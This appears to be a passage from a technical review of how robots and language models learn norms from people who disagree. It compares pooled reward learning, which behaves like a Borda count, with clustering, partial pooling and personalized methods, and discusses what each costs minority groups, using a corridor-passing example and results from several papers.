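Setting the wrong number of types hurt Ess-InfoGAIL. On Pusher, its score fell from 0.90 with the correct six types to 0.74 with three and 0.62 with twelve. With three, traces from the missing types got mixed into the training of the others. With twelve, the method had to use codes that the data didn't need.

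However, Pusher is weak evidence that CoMI-IRL's neural network helps, because the graph alone also scored 1.00 there, as did k-means when Mone set it to find six clusters. The network does help on Reacher and Walker, where the modes overlap in the raw data.

### Twelve groups for six goals

On Reacher, CoMI-IRL found twelve groups although there were six goals. Mone looked at the arm's joints and found that each goal had two groups, which reached it with the elbow bent in opposite directions. This also explains the score of 0.84, which is what splitting each of six equal groups in half would give.

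These groups are real, and an engineer who wants to control the elbow would find them useful, but they reflect different strategies rather than different norms. The true reward depended only on how close the fingertip was to the target, so neither elbow position was better. When Mone combined the reward functions of the paired groups, their distance from the true reward fell from 0.71 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. A designer who treated the twelve groups as twelve sets of norms would have learned each goal less accurately and inferred a norm about elbow position that did not exist.

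The test can't show how CoMI-IRL treats rare groups either, because every mode had the same number of demonstrations. Mone expects groups to be harder to find on the graph when their sizes are less equal. One reason is that traces in a very small group have to be linked to traces outside it. If the graph links each trace to its ten nearest neighbors, a trace in a group of five has at most four neighbors from its own group and at least six from outside.

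CoMI-IRL can also produce a small group where there isn't one. In another experiment, Mone added new behavior after the first training. The method then found too many groups for Hopper and Half-cheetah. For Walker, it split the single new mode into a large cluster and a small one that could be mistaken for a minority.

### Two results from other kinds of data

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used preference ratings of Reddit post summaries rather than demonstrations. They trained a language model along with an embedding for each of 21 annotators, divided the annotators into two groups by their embeddings, and trained a reward model for each group. The pooled reward model picked the preferred summary in 52.1% of held-out comparisons, compared with 53.2% and 52.7% for the two group models.

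Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that grouping improved the models, but a gain of about one point or less is weak evidence for that. All three models were barely better than a coin flip, and the study reports neither repeated runs nor a comparison with randomly grouped annotators. The groups may not be stable either. The most similar annotators listed are 8 and 9 when the embeddings have eight numbers, with a similarity of 0.80, but 3 and 5 when they have 16, with a similarity of 0.45. Even if the eight numbers were random, we would expect about one of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 annotators to reach 0.80.

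A better test compares the learned groups with random ones. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) did this in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, using a language model that predicted which of several movies a person would watch next. Viewing histories record what people did, so they are closer to traces than ratings of summaries are. In the standard training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model produces several answers to a prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the others'. The personalized version instead compares each reward with the past average for the user's group.

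With ten groups, the personalized version was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for standard GRPO. When Wang and colleagues assigned users to groups at random, accuracy dropped to 72.0%. So nearly all of the gain came from who was in which group, rather than from having groups at all. This is much stronger evidence than the annotator study provides.

Beating random groups doesn't show that the groups share norms, or even that they are the best groups. Wang and colleagues formed them by k-means from age, gender and occupation, without using what anyone watched. Beating random groups is also a fairly weak test, since accuracy was still 74.3% when half the labels were random.

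Accuracy was 73.0% with one group, 75.7% with 20, 76.1% with 25 and 74.1% with 50. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was smallest with 20 groups and largest with 50. A separate measure of how compact the clusters were was also best with 20. But accuracy changed so little between five and 25 groups that it gives no strong reason to prefer any number in that range. Very small groups have noisier scores, which widens the gap between the best and worst scores even if the model serves everybody equally well.

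### Checking a group of five people

Suppose a method puts five of the 100 people in the corridor into a group that mostly passes on the left. The robot's designers can check whether the group is real with four tests, each of which rules out a different mistake.

They should first repeat the grouping with different random seeds and different subsets of the data. The same type may get a different number in each run, so they should compare which pairs of people are grouped together rather than the type numbers. Chaumeny and colleagues describe a table for this that gives the share of runs in which each pair ends up together. If the five people rarely end up together, their group is probably an accident of one run.

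Random subsets of people are a poor way to vary the data for such a small group. A random half of the 100 people will include at most one of the five about 18% of the time, leaving no group to find. Keeping everyone and dividing each person's passes, for example into odd and even weeks, works better. If the method reports five people in each half of the data, the probability that at least three of them are the same by chance is less than one in 1,000. But the people in a stable group may still share a strategy rather than a norm. For example, CoMI-IRL's score on Reacher hardly varied between seeds, yet its groups differed only in the elbow.

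Next, the designers should keep every recorded pass but shuffle the codes that show who made it, then fit the model again. After several hundred shuffles, they can see how often a second type improves the fit as much as it did in the real data. Shuffling destroys personal habits, so if the improvement in the real data is no larger than in the shuffled data, there is no evidence of such habits. They should swap codes only between passes made at about the same time and place. Otherwise, the effect of a cart that blocked the right side on Tuesday will look like a habit of the people who came on Tuesday.

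This test has little power for small groups. With three passes per person and a 5% false-alarm rate, a test for personal habits would detect a group of 20 left-norm people among 100 about 60% of the time, but a group of five only about 15% of the time. With a dozen passes per person, it would detect the group of five well over half the time. A negative result after three passes is therefore no reason to drop the group.

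The third check is whether the groups predict new passes by the same people. The designers assign people to groups using earlier passes and test the groups on later ones, preferably from other days. This identifies the five people from the start of this section, who passed on the left three times by luck. They will later pass on the left only 38% of the time, like everyone else, whereas people who follow the left norm will continue at 70%.

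If five people out of 100 follow the left norm, that norm gives each of their passes a probability about 35% higher, on average, than the pooled norm does. Averaged over all 100 people, the improvement is under 2%, which is easy to overlook, so the designers have to score the five separately. They also have to use passes that weren't used to choose the group, because any five people chosen for their left passes will look like a left-passing group in those same passes.

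None of these three checks distinguishes a norm from a shared preference or strategy, so the fourth and last check is to ask the people themselves. Mone suggests comparing groups found in behavior with people's stated intentions, though the experiments so far have used only simulated robots. The questions should be about expectations, such as which side people ought to use and whether anyone would mind if they used the other. The interviewer shouldn't reveal the grouping, since people may agree with a rule just because someone suggests it.

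This is the only check where a small group helps, because the designers can ask every member. They should also ask five people from outside the group the same questions. If all five members say that people should keep left and none of the outsiders do, a split that clean would happen by chance 1 time in 252. If four members and one outsider say so, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 10% of the time, and the designers would need to ask more outsiders or watch for objections in the corridor.

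If the five say that they keep left because they like the windows and don't care what others do, they share a preference, and the robot has no reason to expect anyone else to keep left. Asking them reduces their privacy, since the robot must keep the links between codes and people long enough for someone to find them and ask. It also lets people correct a mistake. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see which group a system has put them in, change it, or opt out of personalization.

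## Learning one pooled norm

If the robot's designers find no evidence of separate groups, or never look for any, the robot will treat all its traces as coming from one type of demonstrator. Most IRL and preference learning works this way by default. Tests often miss small groups, so it matters how a pooled fit handles unnoticed disagreement.

### Matching the average demonstrator

Because maximum-entropy IRL matches the averages in the record, the pooled model of the corridor predicts that 62% of passes will be on the right. The robot's behavior depends on how it uses the model. A robot that samples its actions from the model passes on the right 62% of the time, while one that takes the most likely action always passes on the right. A robot that averages positions, counting right as +1 and left as −1, drives at 0.62 − 0.38 = +0.24, near the middle, where nobody walks. Engineers get this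 result when they train a robot to minimize its squared distance from the demonstrators' positions.

Two walkers pass each other easily if both keep right or both keep left. The table shows how often that happens when a person meets one of the first two robots.

| Robot | Right-norm people | Left-norm people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the model | 55% | 45% | 53% |
| Always passes on the right | 70% | 30% | 62% |

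The sampling robot matches the crowd's habits more closely than the other robot does, but it coordinates with people less well because nobody can predict which side it will take. The other robot does better overall but leaves left-norm people worse off.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if a single expert's reward is a weighted sum of features, an imitator with the same average feature counts is guaranteed to earn the same reward, even if nobody knows the weights. With two types of expert, the pooled averages match neither type's. Suppose each person values a pass on the side their norm prescribes at one unit. People in both groups then earn 0.7 units per pass by their own standards. The sampling robot earns 0.62 by the right-norm standard, 11% less than right-norm people earn, and 0.38 by the left-norm standard, 46% less than left-norm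 people earn.

A pooled fit also counts each trace equally, rather than each person. If the left-norm people used the corridor twice as often as the others, only 57% of recorded passes would be on the right, and the fitted weight for passing on the right would fall from 0.49 to 0.27, although nobody's norm had changed. To count everyone equally, the designers would have to divide each trace's weight by the number of traces from that person, so even learning a pooled norm can require records that show which traces came from the same person.

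### Borda count

Pooled preference learning matches averages too. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by the average probability that a random rater prefers it to another option. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any reward.

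Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of alignment research that uses voting theory, give a short proof. At the best fit, every option y satisfies

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

where z is a randomly drawn option and σ is the Bradley–Terry probability. If the right side were smaller than the left, the model would be predicting too few wins for y, and raising r(y) would improve the fit. Since the right side increases with r(y), the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

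Suppose a designer asks raters to compare three things the robot could do when it meets someone: keep right, stop, or drive down the middle. Each rater answers consistently. Sixty percent follow the keep-right norm and rank the options in that order. The other 40% follow the keep-left norm, but keeping left isn't on offer, so they rank stopping first, driving down the middle second, and keeping right last.

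| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Pooled model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep right or stop | 60% | 42% |
| Keep right or middle | 60% | 78% |
| Stop or middle | 100% | 82% |

Keeping right has a Borda count of 60%, stopping has 70% and the middle has 20%. The model's predictions have the same averages, but each individual prediction is far from correct. The model predicts that most raters prefer the robot to stop rather than keep right, when most prefer it to keep right.

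Whether that is a bad result depends on what the designer wants. Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda count favors broadly acceptable options over ones with intense support and intense opposition. Nobody in the example ranks stopping last. Broad acceptability may be good in a shared norm, but a robot that stops for everybody will deliver slowly.

Developers sometimes replace the raters' answers with the majority's answer before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example, keeping right wins both of its contests and comes first. It would come first whether the majority were 51% or 99%, so the size of the minority no longer affects the result.

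### Strong preferences and prohibitions

Borda count ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical company whose AI assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. In the paper's model, perhaps 80% of the customers have high incomes and would rather see something else. Training on the customers' feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the money.

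Mentioning the grant is better on average but loses most comparisons, like the answer in the earlier example that 90% of raters liked slightly less and 10% liked far more. Borda count scores an option only by the share of other options that each rater likes less than it. If mentioning the grant is a low-income student's top choice, it gets the same score from that student whether it is worth 20 units or 2,000.

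Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, except with some unusual distributions, the pooled ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility when people's deviations from the average are drawn independently from the same distribution for every option. This assumption is reasonable for slips and moods but poor for norms, because a group that forbids something objects to that thing in particular. But the researchers also warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so a designer who hears that one group cares 20 times as much as another should ask why.

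One of their experiments shows that pooling can weaken a prohibition. They used a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness and 25.1% for the pooled model. Pooling had turned something close to a firm rule into one consideration among others, which is a serious problem if the rule is there to prevent harm.

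### How other options change the winner

In the three-way example, the middle is nobody's first choice, but including it changes the result. Without it, keeping right beats stopping by 60% to 40%. Extra versions of an unpopular option can have an even larger effect. In the original corridor, where 80% follow the right norm, keeping right has a Borda count of 80% and stopping has 60%. If the designer adds three more routes close to the middle and people judge them all alike, stopping's count rises to 84% and it wins, although 80% of people prefer keeping right to every other option.

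Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers with close neighbors, but the designer must then decide which answers count as close.

Shirali and colleagues give two examples in which pooled learning fails to pick the option with the highest average reward. They use average reward as their standard because they prove that, under certain conditions, only averages give a well-defined target. The first example concerns the length of a summary, with three equally common types of reader:

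| Type of reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Pooled learning ranks the medium summary first, even though no type strongly favors it and it has the lowest average. Types A and C both prefer it to the short summary, and types B and C both prefer it to the long one. But it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with the other lengths, compared with 49.8% for each of the others, and its fitted reward is only about 0.013 higher. A system that chose lengths in proportion to exp(r) would produce all three about equally often, while one that maximized reward would write medium summaries for everyone. A small error in a pooled reward can therefore have a large effect once a system optimizes that reward.

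In the second example, two equally common types of rater disagree about answers 1 and 2. Answer 2 has the higher average reward, 5 compared with 4.5, but the two are almost tied in direct comparisons. Both types rank a third answer second. When this third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers, pooled learning puts answer 2 first. At 4%, it puts answer 1 first, because answer 1 beats the third answer more often than answer 2 does. Even with unlimited comparisons, the winner depends on how often the third answer is sampled.

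Shirali and colleagues tested whether this happens with real opinions, using Pew Research Center surveys. In one, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car. The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and others (7%), estimated each group's rewards from its answers, and calculated how pooled learning would rank the answers. "Not too likely" came first, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice, had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed the pooled winner.

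They chose this question to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Changing how often each answer was sampled could alter the pooled ranking on 306 of 1,519 questions (20%) and the top answer on 136 (9%). Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled ranking agreed with average reward on most questions, possibly because the political groups often gave similar answers. Even on the electric-car question, respondents were predicting their own purchases, so their answers are weak evidence of what they expect of others. The surveys are best read as evidence that pooling usually does little harm when groups are similar but can give an arbitrary result when they differ.

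### What a distant minority loses

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower bound on the harm to a minority. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to people's comparisons and then trains a language model to earn a high reward. For a given group, they compare the reward of a model trained on the pooled comparisons with that of a model trained for the group alone. Their "impossibility result" is that the difference is at least

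c · [ε(1 − η)]²

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how far its preferences are from the others'. The constant c depends on the features and on how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. The theorem as printed omits the square, but the proof implies it.

With two groups and one pair of options, ε is the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing the first option. If raters chose between right and left as people in the corridor do, the right-norm group would choose right with probability 70% and the left-norm group with probability 30%, so ε would be 0.4. ε(1 − η) would be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the left-norm group and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for the right-norm group. These are the distances from each group's own probability to the pooled 62%. After squaring, the bound for the left-norm minority is 16 times the bound for the majority.

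Doubling the difference between the groups quadruples the bound. Shrinking a minority that is already clearly outnumbered raises its bound less, because the pooled probability can't move past the majority's. If the left-norm group shrank from 20% to 1% of the population, its bound would rise by only about half.

The proof makes several demanding assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features.
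- There are unlimited comparisons.
- The pooled model reproduces the population's average choice probabilities exactly.
- One group is further from the rest than any other group is.

The third assumption often fails, as in the example of keeping right, stopping and driving down the middle. The fourth means that the theorem's "minority" is the most distant group, which may not be the smallest. If two groups are equally far from a third, ε can be zero, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee any loss.

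"Impossibility" is also a strong word for the result. If two groups have different ideal models, any single model will fall short of the ideal for at least one of them, however its designers trained it. This includes the alternative Chakraborty and colleagues propose, a single model trained to improve results for whichever group it currently serves worst. The theorem measures how much the groups lose by sharing a model and shows which group loses more, but it doesn't show that sharing is a mistake.

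Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on both groups and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
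|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The model's accuracy in predicting the minority's choices drops most between equal groups and a ratio of 2:1. At 2:1, the minority still supplies a third of the data, but the model predicts its choices no better than a coin flip. With smaller minorities, it is wrong more often than right. The researchers gave the two groups nearly opposite preferences, so the experiment is closer to a worst case than to a typical population.

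### When a common norm is worth having

Pooling gives each estimate more data. Suppose the minority in the corridor passed on the right 60% of the time instead of 30%. Even if the robot knew who the twenty people were, an estimate of their rate from one pass each would have a typical error of 11 percentage points. The pooled rate, 68%, is 8 points too high on average, and random error brings its typical error to 9 points, so it would still be more accurate than the group's own estimate. With three passes per person, the group's own estimate would be more accurate, with a typical error of 6 points. At the original 30%, the pooled rate would be less accurate even with one pass each, because it would be off by 32 points on average.

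Pooling demonstrations has theoretical support when the differences between demonstrators are mild. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that each teacher's reward function is a random variation on one underlying function. They prove that methods that match average feature counts, as maximum-entropy IRL does, then learn behavior that is approximately optimal for the underlying function, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The assumption would fit a corridor where everyone thinks keeping to the right is proper but some care more than others. The result helps little where some people think keeping to the left is proper, because the underlying function is then an average that they reject.

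A single norm can also serve as a public standard. People can read it, object to it and hold the robot's owner to it, which is harder with a separate norm for every visitor. But someone has to write the norm down first. A neural network with one output is no easier to read than one with several, and even the corridor's single weight of 0.49 doesn't show the disagreement behind it. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) observe that many machine learning systems already combine people's preferences into collective decisions, often without anyone examining the values involved. The designers of a pooled norm should also publish whose behavior they recorded, how much each person counted and which options they compared, so that others can inspect the norm. Shirali and colleagues add that nobody should treat a trained model as a statement of what the population wants,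 even if the averaging is correct.

Coordination is a better reason to pool when people share a space and one person's choice gets in another's way. If nobody ever lapsed, two people meeting at random in the corridor would choose compatible sides 68% of the time under the present mix of norms and 100% of the time if everyone kept right. Which side they agreed on would matter much less than agreeing. A robot that always keeps right helps people coordinate because they can learn what to expect from it, whereas one that samples from the pooled model does not. The argument doesn't apply to summaries, since one reader's long summary doesn't interfere with another's short one. It also doesn't justify making one group give up a rule that matters to it for its own sake, such as a rule about modesty or food.

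Finally, with a pooled norm, the system doesn't have to classify people. Shirali and colleagues consider a single policy essential when the system can't observe a user's type, and possibly preferable when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Separate models also take more resources to train and store. In the corridor, a robot that guesses each person's norm and acts on the guess will choose a compatible side 70% of the time when it guesses correctly and 30% when it doesn't. It has to guess correctly more than 80% of the time to beat the 62% it would get by always keeping right.

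If the robot had seen three earlier passes from each person and knew both types exactly, it would guess a person's type correctly about 85% of the time. Its success rate would rise from 30% to 44% for left-norm people and fall slightly, from 70% to 69%, for right-norm people. The overall rate would rise only from 62% to 64%, so judged by the average alone, the improvement hardly seems worth the records the robot would have to keep.

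## Learning a norm for each group or person

Guessing each person's norm from three of their earlier passes raised the corridor robot's overall success by only two percentage points, but it raised success with left-norm people from 30% to 44%. Designers who care about the gain for left-norm people can use methods ranging from a separate model for each group to a single model that adjusts to each person's history.

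Separate models are the simplest option when the designers know who belongs to which group. Each reward function depends only on that group's traces, so the majority can't distort the minority's norm. The drawback is that each model has less data. If each person passes three times, a model of a group of twenty has 60 passes to learn from, a model of a group of five has 15, and a model of one person has three.

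### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates each group's norm from its own data and, to a degree set by how little data it has, from everyone's. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses the standard formula, which works for groups and for individuals. For a group or person j,

estimate_j = ω_j · own_j + (1 − ω_j) · pooled

ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

Here own_j is the estimate from j's data alone, V_j is the variance of this estimate due to limited data, and τ² is the variance of the true values across groups or people. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it moves each estimate toward the common average.

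In the corridor, people's true rates of passing on the right are 70% or 30%, so τ² is 0.0256. After n passes, V is 0.21/n. After three passes, a person's own record therefore gets a weight of 0.27. If they passed on the left all three times, their estimated rate of passing on the right is 45%, between their own 0% and the pooled 62%. From the ninth pass on, a person's own record gets more than half the weight.

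Shrinkage lowers the average error, but the benefit is uneven. The table shows the typical error in a person's estimated rate, in percentage points.

| Person | Own record only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Right norm, 3 passes | 26 | 9 |
| Left norm, 3 passes | 26 | 24 |
| Right norm, 10 passes | 14 | 9 |
| Left norm, 10 passes | 14 | 16 |

After ten passes, partial pooling makes the estimates for left-norm people worse. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) explains that this is likely when a group's own estimate is already precise or when the group is far from the center toward which the formula moves its estimate. A mixture model reduces the problem because it has a center for each type. For someone with three left passes, it estimates a 76% chance of following the left norm, which gives an expected right-pass rate of 40%.

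Raj tested the formula on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 raters, he fitted a line that predicted the rater's scores from a shared reward model's output. The typical error was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with partial pooling. Partial pooling was more accurate than separate lines for 77% of raters.

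This is good evidence for partial pooling but weak evidence about disagreement, because the correction adjusted for how people use a scale, which reveals little about what they think is right. Much of the gain came from learning who generally gives high or low scores, and that part remained even when Raj scrambled the reward model's output. The correction also left the model's accuracy at picking the preferred of two answers unchanged at 68.3%.

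For demonstrations, *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a penalty to ordinary maximum-entropy IRL:

λ‖θ_i − θ̄‖²

Here θ_i is the list of reward weights for demonstration i, θ̄ is the average list, and λ sets how strongly the method pulls each list toward the average. The shared prior in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* has a similar effect. If the reward functions have nothing in common, no such method can do better than fitting each one separately.

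### New demonstrators as combinations of known strategies

A newcomer may resemble several earlier demonstrators in part. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, present a method called FLAIR for demonstrators who arrive one after another. It extends multi-strategy reward distillation, which separates a shared task reward from the rewards of individual strategies, and it doesn't need strategy labels. For each new demonstration, FLAIR takes these steps:

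1. It tries many random combinations of the strategies it already knows and picks the one that comes closest to the demonstration.
2. If the match is good enough, it stores only the weights of that combination.
3. If not, it learns a new strategy from the demonstration and keeps it if it fits better than the combination.

On three simulated tasks, finding a combination of strategies took about 78% less practice than learning a strategy from scratch to the same standard. Chen and colleagues also generated 100 demonstrations per task from five basic strategies and random mixtures of them. FLAIR kept 17, 10 and 6 strategies on the three tasks, far fewer than the number of demonstrations but more than the five basic strategies behind them.

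The researchers then taught a robot arm four table tennis strokes and asked 28 people to demonstrate their preferred stroke. The participants rated FLAIR's combinations higher than strokes learned from scratch, for playing the ball (66.9 against 56.6) and for matching their own style (96.6 against 90.0). Demonstrations from real people are rare in this field.

FLAIR averages the actions of the known strategies, so it is better suited to norms about amounts than to norms about which of two things to do. Averaging works for strokes because a push can lie between a topspin and a slice. It also works for following distance, where keeping 30 meters away is between keeping 20 and keeping 40. But the average of passing on the right and passing on the left is walking down the middle, which follows neither norm.

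The order of arrival matters too. Chen and colleagues warn that FLAIR may model later demonstrators poorly if the first ones weren't diverse. This is likely to affect people who follow a minority norm. If the first twenty demonstrators all follow the majority norm and the twenty-first doesn't, FLAIR may model that person as a combination of majority strategies that is just close enough to pass the threshold.

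### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, combine rewards instead of actions, which avoids the walk down the middle. They model the reward that person h gives to answer y as

r_h(y) = w_h1 φ_1(y) + … + w_hd φ_d(y)

Everyone shares the same features φ, but each person has their own weights w. In the corridor, a single feature for passing on the right would be enough, with a weight of 0.85 for some people and −0.85 for others. In harder tasks, a neural network learns the features from many people's comparisons. For a new person, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights, which takes little data.

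To test this, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and simulated raters who liked or disliked each one. Given ten comparisons from a new rater, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. The large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

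As a control, Barreto and colleagues also learned features from the pooled comparisons without telling the model who had made each choice, then fitted personal weights to those features. This worked no better than the pooled model. A designer who wants to learn each person's norms therefore can't rely on training with anonymous data and adding personalization at the end, because the features that distinguish people may already be missing.

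They also prove that, for a fixed total number of comparisons, their bound on the error is lowest when each comparison comes from a freshly drawn rater, so many answers from a few people can't make up for leaving others out. The bound concerns how well results on the training data carry over to the population. Learning one person's weights still takes repeated observations of that person. They show in the same analysis that when everybody agrees, a model that distinguishes between people may need more data than a pooled one to do equally well.

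### Inferring a person from a few answers

Variational preference learning (VPL) goes further and learns how to read a person's history. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder q takes several comparisons by one person and produces a probability distribution over a code z, a short list of numbers that describes the person. A reward model then uses the code to predict that person's choices. Training maximizes

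E[log P(choice | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | history) ‖ p(z))

The first term is large when the code predicts the person's choices between answers A and B. The second measures how far the person's distribution is from a common starting distribution p(z), so it keeps the code near the average unless the history is evidence for moving it. This resembles partial pooling, although the network learns how far to move the code.

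Comparisons don't determine the scale of a reward, so different codes can produce rewards of very different sizes. A system that trains on all of them may then mostly serve the people whose rewards are largest. Poddar and colleagues correct this by replacing each reward with the average probability that the person prefers that option to others. This amounts to a Borda count computed separately for each person, so it no longer mixes people who disagree.

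In the simulated robot tasks used to test VPL, simulated people compared outcomes, such as a bowl being put away in different places in a home. Pooled models settled on one goal or chose among the goals at random, while VPL usually inferred the right one. VPL needed half as many questions when it chose them to reveal as much as possible about the code.

VPL also predicted 74.8% of the choices of two simulated users who judged chatbot answers, one by helpfulness and the other by honesty. The pooled model predicted 49.8%, but that comparison exaggerates the benefit because Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which the users agreed. A model that couldn't distinguish the users therefore had to score near 50%. With four users, who agreed on some pairs, the gap was smaller, 61.5% to 53.5%. Barreto and colleagues tried to reproduce the four-user test with reward features and reached 61.6%.

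Another approach starts with individuals and groups them later. In Ma, Jiang and colleagues' *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a system picks one of several generated answers for each user and learns from the feedback. Once it has learned enough about users' favorite answers, it clusters users whose favorites match and pools their feedback. Two people can share a cluster if they rank answers in the same order, even if one cares much more than the other. Pooling reduces the data needed, as long as the system doesn't do it too early.

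### What uncertain membership costs the minority

All these methods must infer what a person is like from a short record, and mistakes in that inference affect some people more than others. Suppose the corridor robot knows both types exactly and assigns each person to the more likely one. The table shows how often it recognizes people's norms correctly.

| Passes seen | Left-norm people | Right-norm people |
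|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 34% | 97% |
| 5 | 53% | 97% |
| 9 | 73% | 97% |

Since right-norm people are four times as common, a single left pass probably comes from a right-norm person who lapsed. The robot needs at least two more left passes than right passes before it classifies someone as left-norm. Even after nine passes, it classifies more than a quarter of left-norm people as right-norm, although both groups lapse equally often.

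This happens whenever the noise is symmetric, meaning that each possible record s has a mirror image s′ that is as probable under one type as s is under the other. In the corridor, the mirror image of a record swaps left and right. The proof takes two steps:

1. If s leads the robot to choose the rarer type, s must be more probable under the rarer type than under the commoner one. Its mirror image s′ is then more probable under the commoner type, which also has the larger share, so s′ leads the robot to choose the commoner type.
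2. For every record that lets the robot recognize a member of the rarer type, there is therefore an equally probable record that lets it recognize a member of the commoner type. So the robot can't recognize the rarer type more often.

The argument comes from the first half of a proof in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025). The paper studies a recommendation system that is meant to give everyone what they like but receives only a noisy signal of their type. In one version, the signal is a number drawn from a bell curve centered on 0 for the minority and 1 for the majority. If the minority is 20% of the population and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best possible system gives 62% of the minority and 95% of the majority what they like. It offers the minority's option 16% of the time.

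Haupt also states a stronger theorem, that with symmetric noise the system never offers the minority's option more often than the minority's share of the population. This is false. Suppose the signal is either "minority" or "majority" and is correct 90% of the time. With a 20% minority, 18% of all people are minority members with a correct signal and 8% are majority members with a wrong one. Someone with a "minority" signal is probably in the minority, so the system offers the minority's option to everyone with that signal, 26% of the population. The error is in an intermediate step of Haupt's proof, which implies that with a 20% minority, a signal leading to the minority's option is at most a quarter as probable as its mirror image. Here the "minority" signal has a probability of 26% and its mirror image 74%, so it is more than a third as probable. A further theorem about how well the two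 groups can fare depends on the false one and fails in the same example.

With the two-valued signal, a small change in accuracy can also determine whether the system ever offers the minority's option. At 79% accuracy, it would never do so, because even a "minority" signal would more often come from a member of the majority. At 81%, it would offer the option 31% of the time. A designer who checks only how often each option appears could therefore see too many minority recommendations and miss that the system still misjudges about a fifth of the minority.

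Haupt points out that the minority can do better than the majority when the noise isn't symmetric. A strict norm is easier to detect than a loose one, so if left-norm people passed on the left 95% of the time instead of 70%, the robot would recognize 98% of them after five passes, compared with 97% of right-norm people.

Designers can also reduce the gap by choosing a different rule. If the robot ignored the population shares and went by the side each person took more often, it would recognize 78% of each group after three passes. It would then take a compatible side 61% of the time with both groups. The likelier-type rule averages less than three points more, at 64%, because it does much better with right-norm people. Always keeping right would also do slightly better than the equal rule, at 62%.

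### Why personalized models can do worse than pooled ones

A wrong guess about someone's type can be worse than no guess. With left-norm people, the pooled robot that samples its side takes a compatible side 45% of the time, because it goes left on 38% of its passes. The robot that guesses types after three passes takes a compatible side only 44% of the time, because it fully commits to the wrong norm for two-thirds of left-norm people.

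In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in reward models for chatbots. Their main test used Personal-LLM, a dataset in which ten existing reward models score eight answers to each prompt. They simulated 100 users by giving each a set of weights on the ten models, so all the preferences are artificial. Each user supplied 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing. The minority was the 15 users whose choices the other users shared least often.

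Besides the pooled model and VPL, they tested two other personalized models. Group preference optimization (GPO) trains a network to adapt to a user from examples, and P-RLHF learns an embedding for each user. They also tried P-RLHF with extra weight on the minority's comparisons.

| Model | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy for the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% |
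| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% |
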